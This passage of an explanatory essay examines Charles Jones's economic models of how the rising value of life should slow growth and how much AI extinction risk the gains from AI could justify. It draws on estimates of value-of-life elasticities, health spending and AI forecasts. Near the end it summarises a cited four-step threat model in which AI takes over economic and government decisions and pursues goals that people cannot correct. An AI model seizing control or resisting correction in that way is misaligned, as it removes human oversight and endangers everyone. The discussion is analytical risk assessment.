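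The elasticities also come from a straight line fitted to the VSL and family income at several points in the wage distribution. The line has a negative intercept, so the elasticity is above one at every income and falls towards one as income rises. The line also implies that the VSL is zero at a family income of about $21,000, which cannot be right. Allowing the line to curve gave similar elasticities, between 1.16 and 2.06, so the result does not depend entirely on using a straight line. But both fits compare different workers, and better-paid workers may differ from the others in more than income.

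Even if the figure of 1.44 is correct, it implies a γ of only about 1.27. Utility would have a ceiling about 61 percent above its present level, compared with 17 percent when γ is 2. The estimate supports a ceiling on utility but not the most cautious versions of Jones's model.

### Whether the link between the two is wrong

In *Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income*, Evans and Smith question this link. A family with an unexpected medical bill can make up the loss by working more or retiring later. This response changes both the family's measured aversion to risk and its elasticity, and commitments such as a mortgage affect the response. Evans and Smith used data on older Americans to study whether people leave work when their spouse falls ill.

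They say their model reconciles some of the discrepancies. It is most convincing for sudden losses. If a whole society grows richer over several decades, people have time to change their jobs, houses and mortgages, so the simple rule should be a better guide.

The puzzle becomes much smaller if we accept Chetty's estimates. A γ between 0.71 and 0.97 implies an elasticity between about 0.9 and 1.1, close to the OECD's recommended value of 1. The lower American estimates, near 0.5, would still be hard to explain. But accepting Chetty's estimates also weakens the case for caution about AI, because utility then has no ceiling and the value of life rises about as fast as consumption.

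### Objections to a ceiling on utility

Jones finds unbounded utility unappealing because it would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. This is a reason to distrust the function at extreme levels of consumption, but it does not show that γ is 2.

One objection to a ceiling is that growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. Nobody in 1870 could buy antibiotics, and the sushi example omits such inventions. Price statistics also measure them poorly. Jones cites a study of cataract treatment between 1969 and 1994, in which a conventional price index rose by 9.2 percent a year and one that partly allowed for better treatment rose by 4.1 percent. If official figures miss such improvements, real consumption has grown faster than measured, and a given rise in the VSL implies a lower elasticity and a lower γ.

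New technology might also improve life in ways that do not count as consumption. The model rules this out by holding ū constant. With γ = 2, raising ū from 7 to 8 would add as much utility today as making consumption infinite.

Concern for status has the opposite effect. If people enjoy a large house partly because it is larger than their neighbours' houses, they gain less when everyone's house grows. Studies of individual pay and spending would then overstate what a society gains from growth. They might also understate what the society should pay for safety, because a person who buys safety alone falls behind the neighbours, which does not happen when everyone buys it together.

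It is harder to tell whether habits strengthen or weaken the case for caution. People who get used to higher consumption gain less from it in the long run, which strengthens the case. But habits also make sudden cuts in consumption painful, so people may look very averse to risk in the short run even if their utility is not strongly curved over a lifetime. Chetty notes that studies of national data find evidence of habits, while a study of individual households does not.

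As with the elasticity studies, the hardest problem is extrapolation. Equitable Growth (2025), a Washington research organisation, published a proposal to weight costs and benefits by household income. The weights stay constant below about $14,000 and above about $140,000, measured after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. Between those limits, they fall from 5 to 0.2, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.4. Researchers know little about marginal utility outside that range, and ten times today's average American consumption would be about $400,000 per person, well above that range.

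The standard function fails at low incomes if γ is high. With γ = 2 and a v of 6 today, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which in the model means a life worse than death. Jones notes that average income in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption rose in proportion, the average American of 1870 would fall well below this threshold. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about $100 a year. In *Life and Growth*, Jones dismisses the problem because he considers the threshold very low for plausible values, but it is not low with γ = 2 and the later paper's starting point. A γ of 2 cannot hold across the whole range of human incomes, which makes it harder to trust the same constant at incomes far above today's.

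If γ can change with income, whether utility has a ceiling matters less than its curvature over the first stretch of growth. If γ is 2 until consumption has risen tenfold and 1 afterwards, utility has no ceiling, but doubling it from today's level would require consumption to grow by a factor of about 10^23. If γ is instead 1 for the first tenfold rise and 2 afterwards, utility has a ceiling 55 percent above today's level, and most of the gain comes during that first tenfold rise. For any plausible growth, the function without a ceiling therefore gives less reason to gamble. Only a singularity, with infinite consumption, would reverse the comparison.

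## Why a richer economy may choose slower growth

If the value of life rises faster than consumption, an economy that can trade growth for safety should give up more growth as it becomes richer. Jones developed this argument in *Life and Growth*, a 2011 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016. Its examples of technological dangers include nuclear accidents and bioengineered viruses, but not AI.

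The paper contains two models. In one, growth itself is dangerous, and a society that has become rich enough stops growing. In the other, researchers can work on either consumer goods or life-saving ones, and growth in consumption slows but never ends.

### Choosing a growth rate

In the simpler model, people live for two periods, youth and old age. Each generation picks a growth rate, g, while it is young, and its consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀(1 + g) in old age. The chance of surviving to old age is e^(−δ(g)), where the death rate δ(g) increases with g, so faster growth is more dangerous. Jones compares the choice to that of a driver who can go slowly and safely or fast and recklessly.

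The generation maximises u(c₀) + e^(−δ(g)) × u(c), and being dead again has a utility of zero. At the best growth rate,

u′(c) × c₀ = δ′(g) × u(c).

The left side is the benefit of slightly faster growth. Raising g by one unit adds c₀ units of consumption in old age, each worth the marginal utility u′(c). The right side is the cost. Faster growth raises the death rate by δ′(g), and people who die lose the utility u(c) they would have enjoyed in old age.

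If the danger is proportional to growth, so that δ(g) is a constant δ times g, the condition becomes

1 + g = 1 / (δ × v(c)).

The higher v(c), the relative value of a period of life, the less growth a generation wants.

With a δ of 0.1, a generation that chose 10 percent growth would face about a 1 percent risk of dying before old age. In Jones's own example, γ is 0.5 and v stays at 2, so every generation chooses to make itself five times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of an early death in return.

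When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises without limit and growth eventually stops. Suppose v starts at 6, γ is 2 and δ is still 0.1. By the same formula, the first three generations choose growth of 27, 12 and 5 percent, and consumption levels off about 57 percent above its starting point. By then v has reached 10, and the danger from any further growth would outweigh the added consumption. Even with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, growth stops, but only after consumption has risen 55-fold.

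The death rate in this model determines what fraction of each generation reaches old age if people face the danger independently, but it is an existential risk if everyone faces it together. In the second case, an economy that grew fivefold every generation would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting ten generations and would be certain to die out eventually. A society with γ at 1 or above stops taking the risk, and if it has survived until then, it lasts forever.

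Whether growth stops completely depends on how the death rate varies with the growth rate. If the death rate rises with the square of the growth rate, for example, very slow growth is almost free of risk. Consumption then keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Jones calls the prediction of constant consumption "somewhat fragile" for this reason.

### Research as Russian roulette

Jones describes this as a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, since most new ideas are beneficial but a few might kill large numbers of people. A 2013 revision replaced the choice of a growth rate with a simpler decision. Each generation lives for one period and either does research or stops. Research kills the generation with probability π, and otherwise raises its consumption by a fixed fraction ḡ ("g-bar"). For small gains, research is worthwhile if

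ḡ > v(c) × π / (1 − π).

The table applies this rule to a discovery that would raise consumption by 2 percent, again starting from a v of 6.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk today | Highest acceptable risk after consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 150 |
| 1 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 420 |
| 2 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 33,000 |

Most studies find low income elasticities for rich countries. These correspond to the top row, where a richer society accepts more danger for the same percentage gain. With γ at 2 or 3, a society that grows richer soon refuses risks that earlier generations would have taken. Once one generation stops, all later ones do too, because their consumption stays the same and they face the same choice.

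In the 2013 version, a disaster kills only the generation that did the research, and that generation does not care about its descendants. It therefore ignores both the lasting benefit of a discovery and the lives that extinction would prevent. The 2013 version also treats the danger of research as fixed and leaves out research that makes the world safer. Jones considers this last omission serious because technology has arguably saved more lives than it has taken.

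### When researchers can also save lives

The richer model has two sectors. One produces ordinary consumer goods, and the other produces goods that keep people alive, such as medicines, seat belts and pollution scrubbers. People work either as researchers, who discover ideas, or as producers, who use those ideas to make goods. Both sectors turn research into ideas, and ideas into goods, in the same way, so any difference in their growth comes from what people want.

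The death rate is h^(−β), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person. When h rises by 1 percent, the death rate falls by β percent. If β is 0.25, doubling h cuts the death rate by 16 percent.

A social planner divides people between the sectors. In the best division of producers,

workers in the life-saving sector / workers in the consumption sector = β × death rate × value of a life relative to consumption.

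Growth has two opposing effects on the right side. As life-saving goods improve, the death rate falls by β percent for each 1 percent rise in h, so there are fewer deaths left to prevent. As consumption rises, preventing each death becomes more valuable. When γ is above 1 and people are rich, the relative value of a life rises by about γ − 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption.

If γ is above 1 + β, the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls. The planner keeps moving people into the life-saving sector, whose share of workers and researchers approaches 100 percent, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. If γ is below 1 + β, the planner moves people out of that sector and consumption grows as fast as possible. This happens even when γ is slightly above 1, which makes safety a luxury good, because deaths become rare so quickly that preventing the remaining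 ones takes a shrinking share of the economy. Both sectors keep a constant share only if γ equals 1 + β exactly.

The size of the slowdown also depends on how productive research is. Jones summarises this in the ratio αλ/(1−φ), where α measures how much new ideas raise output, λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The ratio equals the feasible growth rate of consumption per person divided by the growth rate of the population, which supplies the researchers. Jones considers values from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

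When γ is above 1 + β, consumption in the long run grows at the following fraction of its feasible rate:

[1 + β(1 + αλ/(1−φ))] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + αλ/(1−φ))].

With β = 0.25, γ = 2 and a ratio of 1, this is 1.5 / 3, or one half. Suppose the population grows by 2 percent a year, so that consumption per person could also grow by 2 percent. The share of researchers who work on consumer goods falls by 0.5 percent a year, so their number grows by 1.5 percent, and their ideas add 1.5 percent a year to consumption per person. The share of producers in the consumption sector also falls by 0.5 percent a year, which leaves growth of 1 percent. After a century, people consume 2.7 times as much as at the start, instead of a possible 7.2 times.

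Consumption keeps growing because the number of researchers can grow even as their share of a growing population shrinks. If the population stopped growing, the feasible growth rate would fall to zero. In the summary of a later paper in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones notes that fertility in rich countries is already below the level that keeps a population stable.

The next table shows the fraction for different values of γ and β, with αλ/(1−φ) equal to 1. The second column gives the income elasticity of the VSL that each γ implies today, based on the conversion from the previous section. The row for γ = 1.27 corresponds to the wage study by Kniesner and colleagues.

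| γ | Implied elasticity today | Consumption growth as a share of the feasible rate, β = 0.10 | Same, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1.17 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 1.27 | 1.44 | 78% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 40% | 50% |

Across the values Jones considers, with γ at 1.5 or 2, the fraction ranges from 33 to 79 percent and averages 56 percent. Effects this large occur only with elasticities of about 1.7 or more. With the OECD's recommended elasticity of 1, growth would not slow.

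The two models differ on whether growth stops because they make different assumptions about what determines the death rate. In the roulette model it depends on growth, so people are safe only if growth stops. In the two-sector model it depends on how advanced life-saving technology is, and new consumer goods harm nobody. Their only drawback is that the people who develop them could have been saving lives. Jones acknowledges that economists have little information for choosing between these assumptions, and expects that adding dangerous ideas to the two-sector model would again stop consumption growth.

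### Whether research has shifted towards health

The two-sector model offers another way to learn about γ. As a country grows richer, research should move towards saving lives if γ is above 1 + β, and eventually move away from it if γ is below that threshold.

To estimate β, Jones compares two trends in the United States between 1960 and 2007. Age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year, while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.29. This is probably too high, because part of the decline in deaths may have come from less smoking or cleaner air rather than from health spending. Estimates for separate age groups between 20 and 80 range from 0.10 to 0.25. The threshold for γ is therefore between about 1.1 and 1.3.

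Research has shifted towards health. Jones estimates that health accounted for about 7 percent of US research and development in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, the share rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and pharmaceuticals also rose from about 4 percent of US patents in 1963 to more than 13 percent in 1999.

The research figures are rough. No agency had published a complete series since the early 1990s, so Jones combined several surveys that overlap and define research differently. Health research also matches the model's life-saving sector poorly, because it includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements but leaves out safer roads and fences around swimming pools.

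More recent figures suggest that the share has stayed at a quarter or more. Research!America's *New Report Shows Growth in Federal and Private Sector Medical R&D Investment* puts US spending on medical and health research at $245.1 billion in 2020. NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, reports in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that research of all kinds cost $937 billion in 2023. The 2020 health figure is 26 percent of that total, and its share of the smaller 2020 total would be higher. But the health figure includes one-time money for Covid-19, and Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, counts spending differently from Jones.

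### What health spending implies about the value of life

Spending on health care gives a longer record than research does. Hall and Jones (2005), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2007, model a planner who divides each person's resources between health care and other consumption. In their basic model the best division satisfies

health spending / other consumption = η × v(c),

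where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent. If η is constant, health care should take a growing share of resources only if v(c) is rising. If η falls, because further gains in life expectancy become harder to achieve, v(c) must rise even faster.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hall and Jones (2004) fitted this model to US data for 1950 and 2000. Over those 50 years, resources per person more than tripled, the share spent on health care rose from 5.2 to 15.4 percent, and life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. The γ that fits these numbers is 1.71.

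With a constant η, the value of a year of life has to rise in proportion to health spending per person, which increased more than ninefold in the same data. This implies an income elasticity of nearly 2, far above most estimates for rich countries.

However, this elasticity depends on the assumption that Americans spent the right amount on health in both years. The fitted model implies a VSL of $8.1 million in 2000. Hall and Jones note that if the true figure was $2 million, the country was spending about twice as much as it should have. Researchers also disagree about how much of the fall in mortality came from medical care. For the more detailed model in the 2005 version, Hall and Jones assume that spending and technology together explain two-thirds of the decline in deaths other than accidents and homicides, and they test one-half as an alternative.

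Their baseline projection, as Jones later described it, has health care taking 33 percent of GDP by 2050. Actual spending has risen more slowly. Health care's share of GDP climbed for half a century before 2010 and then seemed to have peaked, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). The share was 18.0 percent in 2024, which the American Medical Association describes as similar to the past decade's, apart from a jump to 19.7 percent in 2020.

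Health care's share of GDP has since started growing again. CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public insurance programmes, expects the share to be 18.7 percent in 2026 and 20.6 percent in 2034. To reach 33 percent by 2050, the share would have to rise more than three times as fast after 2034 as in that projection. A shortfall would not refute Hall and Jones's model, because they were calculating what a country ought to spend. But incomes rose for a decade while the share stayed nearly flat, which weakens the argument that income drives the trend.

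### Insurance, technology, prices and ageing

Insurance could explain much of the rise in health spending without any change in the value of life. American patients paid 11 percent of health spending out of pocket in 2024, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. Someone who pays so little of the bill has reason to accept treatments worth less than they cost.

Hall and Jones reply that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, although their health systems differ widely. Jones found that it rose in all 16 OECD countries with data for both 1971 and 2010, so American institutions alone are unlikely to be responsible. The comparison does less to rule out insurance in general as a cause, because insurers or governments pay most medical bills in other rich countries too.

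Another explanation is that doctors can now treat diseases that once could not be cured at any price. Jones built a model on this idea in 2004. When he combined medical progress with a programme like Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, the model reproduced the rise in health spending, the gain in life expectancy and the growth of public transfers. Hall and Jones consider the explanation incomplete because nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and willingness to pay helps determine which treatments researchers develop.

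That willingness may come from insurance. In a 2006 paper with Alan Garber and Paul Romer, Jones argued that insurance subsidises the demand for new drugs so heavily that companies could have too much incentive to invent them. The growing shares of health research and medical patents might reflect insurance coverage as much as the value people place on their lives.

Higher prices also raise spending. Between 1950 and 2009, US health spending per person grew by 4.67 percent a year after general inflation, compared with 1.84 percent for other consumption. Adjusting for the official index of medical prices instead lowers the first figure to 3.10 percent, which would mean that relative prices caused about a third of the growth. But the index misses improvements in treatment, as in the cataract example. Jones cites another study that found the real price of treating a heart attack, adjusted for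 quality, fell by 1.1 percent a year between 1983 and 1994. Prices also mattered little in 2023 and 2024. According to CMS, spending grew in those years mainly because people used more care.

An ageing population needs more care at any level of income. CRFB reports that Medicare spending will grow faster than spending by private insurance or Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, partly because the baby boomers are reaching the ages when people use the most care. CMS expects Medicare to cover 22 percent of the population by 2034.

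Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, whose work Jones describes, tried to isolate the effect of income by using changes in oil prices, which raised or lowered incomes in different counties of the southern United States. Hospital spending rose by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, so its share of income fell. Jones objects that these changes were temporary and local. People may save a temporary windfall, and a boom in one county does not change the insurance contracts on offer there. Both objections are reasonable, but there is still no test in the health data that shows an income elasticity above one.

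### The direction of research

In the two-sector model, the rising value of life slows consumption growth without slowing the economy as a whole. GDP includes life-saving goods, and GDP per person eventually grows at the full feasible rate whichever sector people move into.

Jones illustrates this with a simulation of an economy that resembles the United States. Consumption growth falls from 1.6 percent a year today to 1.3 percent in the long run, while growth in GDP per person rises from 1.9 to 3.2 percent. The share of the population working in research rises from around 10 percent to 28 percent. As a society cares more about safety, it therefore does more research but directs it towards different goals.

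The parameters in this simulation are extreme. To match a few facts about the US economy, Jones needed a γ of 2.70, which implies an elasticity of about 3, and a β of 0.60, twice the upper estimate from the mortality data. The simulated economy also spends 36 percent of GDP on saving lives today, twice what the United States spends on health care. Jones presents the simulation as an illustration of what the model can produce, not a forecast.

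The sectors don't have to be separate industries. Jones suggests that engineers can make the same car engine either more powerful or less polluting, and researchers can make an insulating material either easier to manufacture or safer. The planner then decides how much effort to put into each quality of a new technology.

This argument holds only if people can improve safety separately from consumption. An AI system that designs medicines would belong to the life-saving sector, so the two-sector model implies building it quickly. But if building the system also created a risk of extinction, the model would omit that risk, and the decision would look more like Russian roulette.

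## How much extinction risk AI's economic gains could justify

If AI itself creates a risk of extinction, a society that adopts it accepts that risk in exchange for higher consumption. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the published version of the 2023 paper, Jones asks how large a risk the extra consumption could justify. In one model, a social planner runs a dangerous AI for a while and then turns it off. In the other, the planner makes a single, permanent decision about whether to adopt it. Jones finds that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives, but the results below are for AI that raises only consumption.

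### When to turn AI off

While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard rate δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume c forever. The planner picks the T that maximises e^(−δT) × u(c), the chance of survival times the survivors' utility.

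One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, and each year of life lost is worth v(c) times a year's consumption. The planner continues as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and stops when

v(c) = g / δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and tries hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent. At 1 percent, the planner stops when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, up from 6 today.

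| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2% |

At 2 percent, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. v is already 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up", and with logarithmic utility the result depends heavily on them. The AI is worth starting only if the hazard rate is below g/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, the planner runs it for less than seven years and accepts a total extinction risk of about 10 percent, while at 0.5 percent the planner runs it for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50 percent. A lower annual risk therefore leads to a higher total risk, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. Jones does not discuss this implication, but it follows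 from the formula. The total approaches 63 percent as the hazard rate approaches zero. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds 5.5 percent at any hazard rate.

The starting value of v matters just as much. A 3 percent discount rate gives a v of 11, which lowers the highest hazard rate at which the planner would start using the AI to 0.9 percent a year. The planner would then refuse the AI even at 1 percent a year, and so would no longer take the one-in-three gamble.

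Jones focuses on values of γ of 1 or more. A γ of 0.43 matches a typical income elasticity for rich countries. At that value, v falls as consumption rises, so another year of running the AI becomes more attractive the longer it has run. With this γ, at both of Jones's hazard rates, expected welfare eventually rises without limit as the AI keeps running, even though the chance that anyone is still alive falls towards zero.

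### A single gamble

The second model avoids the need to guess a yearly hazard. Adopting AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ, which is now a one-time risk. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever instead of 2 percent. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk, or risk cutoff, is therefore

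δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI).

Jones reduces the weight of future welfare by 2 percent a year. One percentage point reflects discounting after allowing for births, and the other reflects ordinary mortality.

When γ = 2, utility in any year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. A utility of 7 every year forever would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. From this the planner subtracts the discounted shortfalls, 1/c, which shrink as consumption grows. With 2 percent growth, they add up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25. With 10 percent growth, they add up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3. Welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

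In a singularity, consumption becomes infinite, so the shortfall vanishes at once and welfare is 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1 percent. With γ = 3, the cutoff is 1.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 2.6 percent for a singularity.

Infinite consumption adds so little because a society that never adopts AI already gets 325 out of a possible 350. Americans start with a utility of 6 out of 7, and 35 years of ordinary growth at 2 percent doubles their consumption and raises their utility to 6.5. A singularity would raise it only to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway.

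The results are very different near logarithmic utility. With a γ of 1.01, the cutoff is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for a singularity. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones as saying that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right for a γ of 2 or 3, but not for 1.01.

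The 93 percent figure depends on levels of consumption that nobody could reach. With a γ of 1.01, utility has a ceiling of 106, compared with 6 today. Consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^30 to get halfway from today's utility to that ceiling. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity.

### Whether a richer society should accept less

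For a singularity, with γ above 1, the cutoff has a simple formula:

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v(c)] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ / r],

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI and r is the effective discount rate, both 2 percent here. The first fraction is the distance from today's utility to the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. With γ = 2 and a v of 6, it is one seventh. The second fraction is the part of that distance that remains after allowing for ordinary growth, which here is one half. Multiplying them gives one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent.

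A richer society has a higher v and so a lower cutoff. Jones makes this point in words but gives cutoffs only for today's American consumption. The cutoffs for other consumption levels in the next table come from the same formula, with ū unchanged.

| Consumption compared with the US today | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.4 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 94% | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| Equal | 93% | 21% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
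| Twice | 93% | 16% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Ten times | 91% | 8.4% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

With γ = 2, the acceptable risk halves each time consumption doubles. Consumption doubles about every 35 years at ordinary American growth rates, so people in 2060 should accept only half the risk that people should accept today. With γ = 3, each doubling cuts the acceptable risk to a quarter. With γ close to 1, where utility is nearly logarithmic, income has almost no effect on the acceptable risk.

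The same logic applies between countries, and Jones told SIEPR that poorer ones might tolerate more danger from AI than the United States would.

For finite growth rates, the cutoff moves in the opposite direction as income rises if the income elasticity of the VSL is below 1, because v then falls as people grow richer. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the cutoff is the same at every income.

### How much growth AI may bring

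Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and most economists expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year. The accompanying working paper of the same title compares this with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

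The economists also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all software engineers, works at the level of a highly competent chief executive and controls robots that can do nearly any household or factory task. They gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 if it happened, with an 80 percent range from 1.0 to 7.0 percent. Even the top of that range is below Jones's assumption. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The forecasts are for total GDP, so consumption per person would probably grow a little more slowly.

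The survey closed in February 2026 and does not reflect AI progress since then. A later panel was somewhat more optimistic. Its forecasts for rapid AI progress include a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Some scenarios involve much larger economic gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. GDP in that year is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one, where the economy is by then growing by 15 percent a year. The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario. The paper, which the Anthropic Institute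 published, attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out catastrophic risk.

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that large gains may take a long time because "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, hold back the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so even an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. Jones's slides for a talk with the same title include a chart of simulations from a model built with Christopher Tonetti. The chart marks growth rates between 2.3 and 3.0 percent if AI continues the past pattern of automation, and between 4.7 and 13.0 percent if every task improves as quickly as computer chips have. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's essay as strong grounds for expecting little effect on total growth for at least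 a decade or two.

Weak links may not delay the harms, because someone who used a capable AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory could do great harm by damaging only one link. In Jones's earlier model, faster growth starts on the day of adoption. If the risk still came on that day but growth stayed at 2 percent for the first 20 years, the cutoff would fall from 4.9 to 2.3 percent with γ = 2, and from 36 to 28 percent with logarithmic utility.

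### Cutoffs for measured elasticities

In Jones's second model, the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on which measured elasticity is used. The next table extends the model's results to other values of γ and to growth of 3.5 percent. It converts each elasticity to γ using today's v of 6. "No limit" means that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

| Income elasticity of the VSL today | γ | Cutoff with 3.5% growth | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with a singularity |
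|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 96% | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 0.83 | 15% | 80% | no limit |
| 1.17 | 1 | 9.7% | 36% | no limit |
| 1.44 | 1.27 | 5.5% | 16% | 30% |
| 1.57 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 12% | 21% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3.17 | 3 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With the OECD's recommended income elasticity of 1 for the value of statistical life, 10 percent growth would justify an 80 percent chance of extinction. With the elasticity of 1.44 that Kniesner and colleagues found, which is high for a rich country, the same growth would still justify a 16 percent chance. Jones's cautious results require an elasticity of about 2.2 or more.

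People in rich countries make choices about job risks and wages that involve small changes in income. The model extends the preferences behind those choices to growth that never ends, so its results don't show that these people want to take a four-in-five chance of extinction. With an elasticity of 1, half of the welfare from adopting AI comes more than 200 years later, when people consume about a billion times as much as today. With an elasticity of 0.6 and growth above about 3.5 percent, utility grows faster than the discount rate reduces it, so total welfare is infinite and outweighs any finite loss.

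The cutoff falls if growth runs at 10 percent for only 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold, and then returns to 2 percent. With an elasticity of 1, it falls from 80 to 33 percent. With an elasticity of 0.6, there was no upper limit before, and now the cutoff is 67 percent. With logarithmic utility, it falls from 36 to 24 percent. With γ = 2, it barely changes, from 4.9 to 4.8 percent, because most of the benefit comes in the first few decades.

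The cautious results therefore depend much less on the distant future than the permissive ones do. But shortening the period of fast growth does not make the permissive results cautious. A society with the elasticity the OECD recommends would still accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer within 40 years.

### How likely extinction is

Estimates of the risk vary even more than estimates of growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect figures from well-known people in the field. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, puts it above 95 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 50 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says 10 to 25 percent. A group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated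 0.38 percent.

Larger groups give lower numbers than most of these individuals. In March 2026, the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, including about 3 percentage points from AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome like human extinction, although the median was 10 percent for one version of the question.

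A 5 percent risk is in the middle of the disputed range. With 3.5 percent growth, the planner would accept it only if γ were below about 1.3; with 10 percent growth, γ could be as high as almost 2. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below every cutoff in the table. The planner would accept Hinton's 50 percent only in the rows for elasticities of 1 or less with 10 percent growth, or 1.17 or less with a singularity.

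Many of these estimates are too low for this comparison, even if the people who made them are right. The cutoff applies to the risk that follows from adopting powerful AI, but a forecast of extinction by 2100 also includes futures in which nobody builds it. Growiec and Prettner break the overall risk into four steps:

- AI that can do all human work arrives.
- It takes over the main decisions in the economy and government.
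- Its goals conflict with human welfare.
- If its goals were good at first, people cannot correct them when they later go wrong.

Disaster follows if either the third or the fourth step occurs. If each step has a 50 percent probability, the overall risk is about 19 percent. Once such an AI has arrived, the risk is about 38 percent, which is the figure to compare with the cutoff.

The most useful forecasts for this purpose compare fast and slow AI progress directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, a threshold far short of extinction.

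These forecasts allow a rough comparison of the gains and risks of rapid progress. The economists expected rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. In Jones's second model, that gain justifies an added extinction risk of 1.2 percent with γ = 2, 6.5 percent with logarithmic utility and about 10 percent with an elasticity of 1. The experts expected rapid progress to add 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of humanity as one tenth as bad as extinction, so those 8 points equal an extinction risk of between 0.8 and 8 percent, depending on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

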